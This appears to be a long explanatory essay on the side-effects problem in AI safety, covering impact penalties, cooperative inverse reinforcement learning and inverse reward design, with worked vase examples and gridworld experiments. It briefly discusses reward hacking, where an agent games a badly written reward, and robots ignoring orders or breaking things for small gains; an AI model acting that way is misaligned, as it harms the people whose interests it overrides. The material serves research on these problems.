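# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the reward autoencoder as remedies for AI side effects

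## The side-effects problem and the two multi-agent proposals of 2016

In AI safety, a side effect is a change to the world that an AI agent causes while pursuing its task and that its stated reward does not account for. The usual example is a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) opens its discussion of side effects with this example and lists five families of remedy. One family, which involves a second party besides the agent, contains two proposals. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and an agent play a game toward a goal that only the human knows. With a reward autoencoder, designers train the agent so that an observer can infer its goal from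 its actions.

### Why nobody can list all the vases

Penalizing the robot for breaking the vase solves the problem for that one vase. The robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could find and penalize every such disruption in advance. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives everything else zero value, so an agent that maximizes it may cause major damage for a tiny gain on the task. In an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, Dario Amodei called such systems "literal minded". He added that people never do only one task. A parent driving the children to school, for example, also takes care not to run anyone over.

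*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes two incidents involving household robots. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and kept going, smearing the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The paper notes that the hair problem was discovered only after the product reached Asia. A designer who has never seen people sleep on the floor will not include this hazard in a list of side effects to avoid.

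Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the ideal reward into a task part and an environment part, which helps show how much a designer must specify. The task part covers what the designer built the agent to do, and designers usually get it roughly right. The environment part has to cover everything that should stay as it is. Specifying this part is related to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every fact.

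Lindner and colleagues count only the side effects that would remain if an oracle supplied the best possible policy for the stated reward. This excludes a robot that breaks the vase because it is still learning to steer. Saisubramanian and colleagues use a broader definition. They include self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road, because the cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward startles the birds. The goal of not hitting obstacles was sound, and learning more about what people want would not have made the cars move. Remedies that work by learning a person's wishes can therefore address only part of this wider class.

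### Agents, rewards and a box in a corner

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a robot or a program in a simulation. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. The reward function scores its states or actions, and training pushes the agent toward the policy with the highest total score. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of this setup. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

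Researchers often study side effects in gridworlds, small boards of cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a suite of them in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, including one in which a box blocks the way to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and every step costs one. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. A longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it back. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which still uses this level, reports that the short route earns 45 points on the visible score and 35 on the hidden one, while the longer route earns 43 on both. An agent that maximizes the visible score therefore pushes the box into the corner to gain two points.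 The two learning agents that Leike and colleagues tested on the suite learned the visible rewards quite well but did badly on the hidden scores in levels of this kind, as expected, since neither had a mechanism for handling the problem.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds good behavior. IRL algorithms assume that the observed behavior is optimal or nearly so. This approach is attractive for avoiding side effects because designers don't have to write down everything that matters. For example, someone who walks around every vase gives evidence that vases matter.

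### Five families of remedy

Amodei and colleagues sorted their suggestions as follows.

- Defined impact penalty: the designer writes down a measure of change to the environment and subtracts it from the reward.
- Learned impact penalty: the agent learns over many tasks which changes to avoid, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both leave the furniture standing.
- Penalized influence: the agent loses reward for getting into a position where it could easily do damage, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics.
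- Multi-agent approaches: CIRL and the reward autoencoder.
- Reward uncertainty: the agent treats its reward function as uncertain and starts from the assumption that a random change is more likely to be bad than good.

The impact penalty had a head start. Stuart Armstrong had discussed low-impact agents informally in *The mathematics of reduced impact* in 2012, and on the day Google announced the 2016 agenda Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, picked out the meaning of "low impact" as one of its key challenges. Two years later she and her colleagues at DeepMind gave the idea a standard form. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

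r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where r is the task reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, s_{t+1} is the state that results, s′_{t+1} is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far the two lie apart, and β sets how much the difference costs. With a sensible β, an agent told to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the task reward outweighs the penalty, and an agent told to cross the room goes around the vase, because the few steps it would save do not.

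Most of the difficulty is in choosing the baseline against which side effects are measured. Amodei and colleagues had already noted that if the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, the agent would resist every change, including those made by other people. Krakovna and colleagues produced this behavior in a toy sushi restaurant, where the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. If the baseline is instead the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline world. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both failures by comparing each state with the one that would have followed had the agent skipped only its latest action, and by measuring how many states the action puts out of reach.

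That repair has drawbacks. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, so that the wind can blow in and topple a vase. The penalty applies only once, when the door opens, and gives the agent no reason to close it again. Skipping an action can also be unsafe, for example when steering a car on a highway. Their more basic objection is that an impact penalty depends on the size of a change, even though some changes are neutral and some are welcome. They argue that the existing measures still need some notion of which changes are which. The multi-agent passage of 2016 starts from the same point.

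### The multi-agent passage

Amodei and colleagues gave the multi-agent approaches three short paragraphs. They first claim that avoiding side effects is a proxy for something people care about more, which is avoiding negative externalities, the harm an agent's action does to someone else's interests. They write, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." A designer would really want an agent that understands all the other agents around it, including humans, and does not harm their interests.

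This shifts the concern from the state of the room to the people who use it. A robot that jolts open a jammed window while moving its box has changed the environment, and an impact penalty may count this against it, but if everyone in the room is glad of the air, there is no externality. Conversely, some losses to people hardly register as changes in the environment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies assistants that help one user in ways that leave a bystander with less influence over what happens next. Measures based only on outcomes, or on which states remain reachable, can miss that loss.

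Still, the proxy is a decent one. Earlier in the same section, Amodei and colleagues argue that we should expect side effects to be negative on average, because they disrupt a status quo that may already reflect what people prefer. An impact penalty requires only that this average holds. An agent that tracks externalities has to know whom a change affects and how they feel about it, which is much harder, and the first proposal runs into trouble with this requirement.

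That proposal is CIRL, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues presented in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Amodei and colleagues describe it in half a sentence, as an agent and a human working together to achieve the human's goals, and then discuss a different use for it, ensuring that an agent does not stop a human from shutting it down. They do not explain how the game would keep an agent from breaking a vase. The obstacle they name is that researchers were "a long way away from practical systems" with a model rich enough to avoid undesired side effects in general.

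Amodei and colleagues are concerned with everyone whose interests the agent might harm, but they don't address the fact that a CIRL game has only one human in it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a version for a group of people with competing objectives only as an interesting extension. In the two-player game, a neighbor's vase is safe to the extent that the human player cares about the neighbor. CIRL also overlaps with the approaches that Amodei and colleagues list as reward uncertainty, since the CIRL agent is unsure of the reward too. Unlike those approaches, CIRL adds a person who knows the reward and whose actions carry information about it.

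Amodei and colleagues describe the reward autoencoder in three sentences and credit the idea to the researcher Greg Wayne in a footnote. An autoencoder is a neural network that turns an input into a code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Here the input is the agent's reward function, the code is the agent's actions, and the reconstruction is an outside observer's guess at the goal. Amodei and colleagues call the aim "goal transparency". They conjecture that training an agent to make its goal readable would discourage side effects without anyone having to define them, because actions with many side effects "might be more difficult to decode uniquely".

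The reward autoencoder fits awkwardly with the externality argument. Like CIRL, it involves a second party, but for a different reason, and it does not take that observer's interests into account. A side effect that everyone likes would still count against the agent if it made the agent's goal harder to infer, while a harmful one that left the goal easy to infer would not.

Amodei and colleagues warn that their approaches to side effects and to reward hacking, in which an agent games a badly written reward, are "preliminary ideas that have not been fully fleshed out". In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) described all five of the paper's research problems as minor issues for the systems of the time.

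### The experiment they proposed

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" ends its section on side effects by proposing an experiment. An agent pursues a simple goal, such as moving a block, in a toy environment full of obstacles, such as vases, that it is not told to avoid. The goal stays the same, but the obstacles are rearranged at random in every episode so that the agent cannot succeed by memorizing one room. If the agent learns to avoid them anyway, the next step is to test it in real environments, where side effects are more varied. Ultimately, Amodei and colleagues wanted to see successful transfer to totally new applications, whether the approach was a penalty or a multi-agent policy.

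The 2017 box level has the unmentioned obstacle but only one small puzzle to solve. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) comes closer to the side-effects problem. Its levels are generated by a program and run on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbors. The agent earns points for building patterns in some places and clearing them in others. Between these places are fragile green patterns that earn it no points, and a separate safety score measures how much it has disturbed them compared with a run in which it did nothing. Standard agents did the task well but caused a lot of damage. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained an agent on four SafeLife tasks with a penalty for changing its own ability to pursue one randomly generated goal. It completed the tasks and avoided many of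 the side effects, though it performed slightly worse.

So impact penalties were tested roughly as described in the 2016 agenda, but the multi-agent proposals were not tested on these boards. Leike and colleagues left multi-agent problems out of their suite because these were harder to specify as gridworlds. Their review of remedies for side effects covers impact, influence and reward uncertainty, but neither CIRL nor the reward autoencoder. Wainwright and Eckersley included no multi-agent tasks in their first release. A CIRL agent would have had no human there to learn from, although a researcher could have added an outside observer for the autoencoder.

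CIRL nonetheless grew into a general theory of assistance games, in which an agent serves a person whose goals it has to work out. Nobody appears to have built the reward autoencoder for the purpose Wayne suggested. The narrower question is whether either proposal, as a remedy for side effects, ever got an agent to avoid a vase that no one had mentioned and, if not, whether the idea failed or nobody tried it.

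## How a cooperative game could prevent a side effect

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented CIRL as a definition of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what its user wants. A side effect is one way to fail at this, since the user cares about the vase and the machine lacks that information. In a CIRL game, the robot's payoff is the human's reward throughout, and both players can take into account what the robot doesn't know. Running ordinary IRL on the user and giving the robot her reward function as its own would have two flaws. A robot that watched her make coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself. She would also teach the robot very little by making coffee efficiently, because she would have no reason to show it where the spare coffee is.

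### The rules of the game

A CIRL game consists of the following parts.

- S: the possible states of the world. Both players can see the current one.
- A_H and A_R: the actions open to the human and to the agent.
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R): the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ: the possible reward parameters. The actual one, θ, fixes what the human wants, and only she sees it.
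- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ): a single reward function that both players share.
- P₀(s₀, θ): the prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ. Both players know it.
- γ: a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

A game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ from the prior. At every step, both players look at the current state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, and the world moves to its next state. The agent can base its choices on the states and actions it has seen but not on the rewards, so it can't learn what a vase is worth by breaking it and checking the reward. Although no rule requires it, the human has a reason to teach and the agent has a reason to learn, because they share the reward and only the human knows what it is.

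In the room with the vase, the state records where the person, the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. Part of θ is the value that the person puts on the vase. When she crosses the room, the agent sees which way she goes and updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, θ)

Here b(θ) and b′(θ) are the probabilities the agent assigns to θ before and after the update. The last factor is the probability that a person with that θ would act as she did in state s. The agent gets this factor from a model of human behavior that the designer must supply.

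### Why the agent's belief is all it needs

Games in which two cooperating players know different things are usually extremely hard to solve, because a good policy may depend on everything each player has seen. CIRL is easier because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a problem with a single decision-maker, a coordinator who sees the states and both players' actions but not θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the agent what to do and gives the human one instruction for each possible θ. She follows the instruction for her own θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a Markov decision process with part of the state hidden. By Theorem 1 of the paper, this POMDP has |S| · |Θ| states, and its policies can match the total reward of any pair of policies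 in the original game.

Some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the agent's belief about θ. Earlier events matter only because they changed the room, which both players can see, or revealed something about θ, which is reflected in the agent's belief. If two histories lead to the same state and belief, the agent loses nothing by acting the same way in both.

The reduced problem is still hard because the number of lists the coordinator can choose from grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. With two possible human actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 2^10 = 1,024 lists at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) therefore describes all but trivial CIRL games as difficult to solve with this method, and it offers a faster one.

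Theorem 2 covers the case that matters most for the vase, in which a human demonstrates something and then leaves the agent to work alone. The agent receives no more evidence after the demonstration, so its belief about θ stays fixed. By the theorem, its best policy is the one that maximizes reward for the mean θ under that belief. When the reward is linear in θ, a plan's expected reward over the possible θs equals its reward at the mean θ.

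In the paper's example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose all values of θ are initially equally likely and the robot expects two staples only from someone whose θ is below 1/3. If it sees the human make two staples, it considers all values between 0 and 1/3 equally likely, so it acts as though θ were 1/6 and makes 90 staples.

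An agent that maximizes mean reward ignores the spread of its belief, so uncertainty alone does not make it careful. Risk-averse planning, which gives bad outcomes extra weight, is a later addition. The game also has no impact penalty. If the human doesn't care about the vase, an agent that plays perfectly will break it to save a few steps, and it will be right to. Protection can come only from the agent's prior, from evidence in the human's behavior, or from the chance to ask before doing something irreversible.

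### The vase in numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show how each kind of protection works. The direct path across the room earns the robot a reward of 10 and breaks the vase. The detour earns 8. If the person values the vase, breaking it lowers the reward she and the robot share by 20. The robot initially assigns a 5% probability to her valuing it. The direct path is then worth 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9 on average, which is more than 8, so the robot breaks the vase. It would take the detour only if that probability were above 10%.

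Now suppose that the robot first watches her cross the room. She can walk around the vase or step over it. According to the robot's model, she walks around with probability 0.9 if she values the vase and 0.2 if she doesn't. She walks around, and the robot's belief rises to

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.19

The expected loss from breaking the vase is now about 3.8, so the direct path is worth 6.2. The robot takes the detour, even though nobody has told it anything about vases.

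A person who knows that the robot is learning can give it stronger evidence of what she values. In the office-supplies game, someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two of them, for a reward of 1.02. Making one of each earns her 1.00, but it leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50 to her, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. She therefore gives up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. This is the idea behind Theorem 3, which states that in some games a human does better by departing from expert behavior, even when the robot expects an expert. Someone who values her vase might likewise walk noticeably farther around it than necessary while the robot is watching.

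The robot can also ask the person what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot asking what the button with the steam symbol on a coffee machine is for. Suppose that asking a question reduces the reward by 0.5 and that the person answers truthfully. At the initial 5% belief, the robot will end up on the direct path 95% of the time and on the detour 5% of the time, so asking is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 − 0.5 = 9.4. This is more than the 9 it expects from going straight ahead, so it asks first. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), makes the general point that uncertainty about what the human wants gives an agent an incentive to seek her supervision. With these numbers, however, the robot asks only while its belief lies between about 2.8% and 75%. Otherwise it acts without asking, breaking the vase below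 that range and taking the detour above it.

Asking the human about a side effect helps only if the agent asks before it does the damage. If the agent must wait for the answer, as in the games in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), it has a reason to keep its options open until then.

The last of the three protections is the prior. Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to value the vase at +20 or −20. It is now far less certain about her wishes than before, but the mean value of the vase is zero. The direct path is worth 10, so a robot with no way to ask breaks the vase. The table gives the expected reward of each choice under the different beliefs.

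| What the robot believes | Direct path | Detour | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance that she values the vase | 9.0 | 8 | 9.4 |
| 19%, after she walks around it | 6.2 | 8 | 9.1 |
| 0.7%, after she steps over it | 9.9 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Even odds of +20 and −20 | 10 | 8 | 18.5 |

The prior protects the vase without any help only if it leans toward +20. With these payoffs, the robot takes the detour once it puts more than 55% probability on +20. Amodei and colleagues listed this approach as reward uncertainty. They noted that such a prior also needs a baseline, so a designer who relies on it faces the same problem that makes impact penalties difficult.

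### A vase that θ cannot describe

All three protections depend on θ including a value for the vase. Suppose the designer described the job with only two features, the time it takes and whether the box arrives. Every possible θ then gives the vase a value of zero. However often the person walks around the vase, the agent can't learn that she values it, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses the agent started with, and none of them gives the vase any value. The agent also expects no benefit from asking about the vase, since every θ favors the direct path.

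Even a direct order may not protect the vase. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers a human's preferences from orders and decides each time whether to obey. Such a robot follows an order only if the ordered action is best under some θ that it considers. If every θ that it considers favors the shorter route, it will ignore an order to go around the vase. In simulations, robots that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and some produced less reward for the human than a robot that followed every order. Robots with unnecessary extra features still produced more reward than the fully obedient robot.

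Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of too many features. The designer then no longer has to specify which objects in the house matter, but someone still has to give the agent features that can represent their importance. A designer who didn't think to list the hair of a person asleep on the floor as something that matters would probably have left it out of the features too.

Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the CIRL paper, calls the result of an incomplete preference model persistent misalignment: the robot keeps taking suboptimal actions with positive probability, however much experience it gains. He also gives general conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete description of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses for that person. For this case, which CIRL can't handle, he names impact minimization and incentives that change over time as theoretical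 solutions. Impact minimization was the first remedy that Amodei and colleagues listed.

An agent might at least notice that something is missing from its hypotheses. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that tracking uncertainty doesn't help here, because the robot considers only which hypothesis is right, not whether any of them is. Their robot arm also estimates how well its hypotheses explain what the person does. In one illustration, it had to learn to carry a cup from a shelf to a table, and it could consider efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. None of the three explained a simulated demonstration that kept the cup away from the person's body. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over all its hypotheses, and its confidence that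 they could explain the demonstration was at the lowest level.

Whether low confidence saves the vase depends on how the robot responds to it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could stop and ask for clarification in joint work, or discard the puzzling input and carry on in other settings. A robot that carried on would break the vase. Low confidence is also an unreliable warning, because a robot with a rich set of hypotheses can often find one that explains a single action fairly well and attribute the rest to noise. It may take a lot of varied human input before no hypothesis fits all of it, but the robot needs to avoid the vase the first time.

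Another option is to make questions depend on something other than θ. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that asks a mentor what to do whenever it reaches an unfamiliar state. In their starting problem, "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no prior knowledge and no help can't tell which is which without trying one. They proved that with a mentor, the agent can do nearly as well as the mentor in the long run, while the rate at which it asks falls toward zero.

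The agent learns which actions the mentor would take instead of inferring a θ, so this is not a CIRL game. It could stop in front of a vase that no reward hypothesis includes, but only if its measure of similarity between states took the vase into account. If the designer left vases out of the description of the world, the agent could still break one. The guarantee also weakens as that description gains dimensions. With n dimensions, the bound on the agent's total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The power is 3/4 for one dimension and 21/22 for ten, which is close to no guarantee.

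### When the human does not behave as expected

The 19% in the vase example came from the robot's model of the person. If that model is wrong, watching her can lead to a worse decision than having no evidence. Suppose she is sure-footed and steps over vases she treasures. Under the model, she has only a 10% chance of doing this if she values the vase and an 80% chance if she doesn't, so the robot's belief that she values it drops from 5% to about 0.7%. The robot would have asked her if it had never watched her, but its belief is now too low to make asking worthwhile, so it breaks the vase.

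The theorems assume that the human is predictable and also that she and the agent follow an optimal pair of policies, which is the best two players can do if they agree on a plan before she sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both players in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality". A real agent has to guess, among other things, whether the person is teaching it or just doing her own tasks.

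*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines that guess with an example similar to the vase. A robot watches a person to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is simply walking (a literal human) is as likely to use the pavement as the grass, while a person who is teaching (a pedagogic human) always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts from even odds and sees the person on the pavement. Its belief that the grass is off limits rises to two thirds if it assumes the person is literal, and to certainty if it assumes the person is teaching.

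In this case, reading too much into the teacher's behavior only makes the robot overcautious, but the same mistake can lead it to break the vase. A robot that expects a teacher to walk around anything she values will treat one careless step over the vase as proof that she doesn't want it.

Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game with a shared payoff, one of the two mistakes is never worse than the other. Write U for the payoff, H₀ and H₁ for the literal and the teaching human, and R₀ and R₁ for the robots that expect them. Then

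U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer two steps hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the human it expects. The middle step holds because the teaching human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. So a robot that takes a teaching human literally never does worse than one that mistakes a literal human for a teacher.

They then tried both robots on demonstrations from 60 online participants, who had to reach a goal on a grid where stepping on some colors of tile loses points. The robot had to work out which of eight reward functions was the true one. The robot that expected literal behavior guessed better even when the participants were trying to teach, though in that condition the difference was not significant. Only 70% of the participants who were trying to teach fitted the model of a teacher better than the literal model.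 This is a problem for CIRL, because its main advantage over ordinary IRL is that it can make use of teaching. Like vases, the penalized tiles are things to avoid on the way to a goal, but the robot knew from the start which colors might carry a penalty.

A robot can also misjudge how reliably the person acts on her preferences. Milli and colleagues showed that this mistake may change what the optimal robot does, because that robot acts on its mean belief about θ. The mistake doesn't affect a robot that uses only the single θ that best explains the orders, at least in their simplified setting, where each decision is independent of the next. But the best-fitting θ leaves out the prior, so a designer who adopts this method gives up one of the three protections against side effects.

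CIRL also assumes that the human knows θ, but people often learn what they like as they go along. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) reports simulations of helpers for people who are still learning their preferences. Helpers that allowed for this learning improved the results, while those that ignored it could do worse than no help. *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, an MIT master's thesis, studies irreversible acts in very small games. The robot rarely did anything irreversible when the human was optimal, but when the human was random or approximately optimal, it did so more often as the goal changed more frequently.

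### What the 2016 experiments measured

The experiments in the original CIRL paper were about teaching. In the first half of each game, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid while the robot's learning algorithm observed. In the second half, the robot started from a random position and acted alone. The reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each a smooth bump around a fixed point on the grid. The weights, θ, were each between −1 and 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 values of θ at random and compared two kinds of demonstration on each.

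The expert demonstrator collected as much reward as possible. The instructive demonstrator gave up some reward to show the robot more about θ, favoring paths whose mix of features matched what the robot would expect from someone with the true θ. On the paper's example grid, the expert went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where the maximum was but little else. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas of high reward, and the robot learned much more about the whole grid.

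The main measure was regret, the reward that the robot lost by acting on its inferred θ instead of the true one. Two other measures compared the inferred and true reward functions, one directly and the other through the paths that each function would produce. Instructive demonstrations did best on all three measures, with both 3 and 10 features. In a follow-up, the researchers varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected her to be good but imperfect. A robot that expected random behavior learned nothing from watching her, and one that expected perfection could not distinguish between the many θs that lead to the same best path.

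Efficient behavior reveals the goal but little about the surroundings, where side effects such as broken vases happen. A human who teaches can fill in some of what is missing, which is somewhat encouraging. But the experiments didn't measure side effects and could not have produced any. The robot was the only thing that moved on the grid, and there was nothing there to break. Both players also knew from the start where every feature was, so the robot never faced anything that its θ couldn't describe.

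## Studies that applied assistance games to side effects

A CIRL agent that maximizes its mean reward does not become careful merely because it is uncertain what a person wants. To protect a vase that nobody has mentioned, a designer has to add something to the game. Researchers have tried two additions: having the agent plan for the worst case, and telling it the true reward later. A student at MIT also tested whether a robot would avoid irreversible acts just because the person's goal kept changing.

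### A reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) aimed to reduce negative side effects, as Amodei and colleagues had defined them a year earlier. Its method, inverse reward design (IRD), is a CIRL game with two turns. The human is the robot's designer, and her only move is to write a reward function after looking at a training environment. The robot then enters a new environment that she did not have in mind and tries to earn the reward she really wants.

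An ordinary agent takes the written reward, called the proxy, literally. An IRD agent treats it as evidence about the true reward, much as an IRL agent treats a demonstration. It assumes that the designer probably chose a proxy that leads to good behavior in the training environment. Suppose the reward for a path is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. The probability that a designer with true weights w writes the proxy w̃ is then

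P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ holds the average feature totals that an agent would collect in the training environment by following the proxy, and β sets how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the proxies she could have written. Dividing by Z(w) keeps the agent from favoring weights that would give any behavior a high reward. Nobody can compute Z(w) exactly for a large set of proxies, because each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore either sampled some proxies or ran ordinary IRL as if the agent had seen β demonstrations with the feature totals φ̃.

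In the main example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that has to reach a pot of gold. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she rewards reaching the gold quickly and staying off the grass where possible. The robot then ends up somewhere with lava. The training environment had no lava, so the lava total in φ̃ is zero, as it would be for any other proxy. The lava weight therefore drops out of the formula, and the agent's belief about it does not move from the prior. The agent does learn something about how Alice trades grass against time. It would likewise learn nothing about vases if the designer had tested it only in empty rooms.

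### Planning for the worst case

This uncertainty does not keep the robot out of the lava, because an IRD agent that maximizes expected reward acts on its mean weights, as does a CIRL agent left to work alone after a demonstration. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that in practice this would differ little from following the proxy. He said that, as far as the robot can tell, lava might be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the gold. If the prior is evenly balanced, lava is harmless on average.

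The robot's caution came from a separate step. The agent draws a sample of weights w₁, w₂ and so on from its belief, and picks the path ξ that does best under the least favorable of them:

ξ* = argmax_ξ min_i w_i·φ(ξ)

The robot in the earlier example breaks the vase because it thinks the person is equally likely to value the vase at +20 or −20. A robot that plans for the worst case goes around, because in that case the direct path earns −10 and the detour still earns 8. But it also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot would eventually have to ask the designer further questions.

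Worst-case planning also requires the designer to choose a reference point. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behavior is best, so the proxy can't reveal that constant, and each sampled reward function comes with an arbitrary one. These constants can determine which sample looks worst. To make the samples comparable, the designer has to pick some behavior and give it the same value, say zero, in all of them. In the vase example, her choice decides what happens:

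- If the detour counts as zero, the direct path is worth −18 or +22. Its worst case is below zero, so the robot takes the detour.
- If the direct path counts as zero, the detour is worth +18 or −22. Its worst case is below zero, so the robot breaks the vase.

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely and that he took a long time to trace the failure to these constants. He concluded that a designer who wants the agent to act differently when it is unsure has to specify what it should do instead. The 2017 team compared three reference points. One makes the robot try to stay where it started, and another makes it try to repeat the kind of behavior the proxy produced in training. The third compares each path with all the others available. Repeating the training behavior worked best, probably because the test maps looked much like the training maps.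 The team expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

With inverse reward design (IRD), the designer must still choose a baseline, which is also the main difficulty with impact penalties. Hadfield-Menell himself presents IRD combined with risk-averse planning as a workable approach to impact avoidance.

In the interview, Hadfield-Menell and the host, Daniel Filan, discussed whether a better prior could replace the worst-case rule. Hadfield-Menell defended risk aversion as a way to allow for catastrophic failures without describing them exactly in the prior. He first suggested a prior that gives more weight to extreme values. Filan replied that this wouldn't be enough if it weighted good and bad extremes equally, and Hadfield-Menell agreed that only the bad side should be heavier. Amodei and colleagues had proposed the same lean toward "changes are bad" under reward uncertainty.

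### The lava experiments

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method, IRD, in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The paper measured how often the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simpler version, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava, even though the designer had never needed to think about lava. The IRD agent did much better than an agent that followed the proxy literally, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that it reliably avoided lava in these simple problems. IRD also reduced reward hacking. In that test, lava looked like the target to one of the robot's two sensors, and the IRD agent headed for a target on which both sensors agreed.

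The harder version is relevant to the problem of a vase that θ cannot describe, because the robot had no feature that stood for lava. The robot observed 50 numbers in each cell, and their distribution depended on the terrain. The designer's proxy reward came from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of target, dirt and grass. The IRD agent still avoided the lava, because weights that would penalize lava's readings fitted the evidence as well as the designer's weights did.

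An agent can therefore be cautious about something nobody has named if its observations distinguish that thing from others and some weighted sum of them could penalize it. All the methods did much worse when the proxy used the output of a terrain classifier instead, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also would not expect IRD to work if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, because a weighted sum of three colors is unlikely to match what the designer wants.

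This experiment is close to the one Amodei and colleagues proposed, in which an agent with a simple goal meets a hazard that nobody told it to avoid. However, the robot doesn't change anything in Lavaland, and the lava mainly threatens the robot itself. The agent learned to stay off unfamiliar ground, which is not quite the same as leaving someone's belongings intact. The designer was also simulated, and in the simpler version the team picked her proxies at random.

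The simulated designer in IRD doesn't try to teach the robot either. She writes a reward that works in training, without considering how the robot will interpret it in other environments. When Filan raised this point, Hadfield-Menell answered that a designer who noticed a gap could add the missing terrain to the training environment. That would work, but it assumes that she has already thought of whatever the robot might damage, such as a vase.

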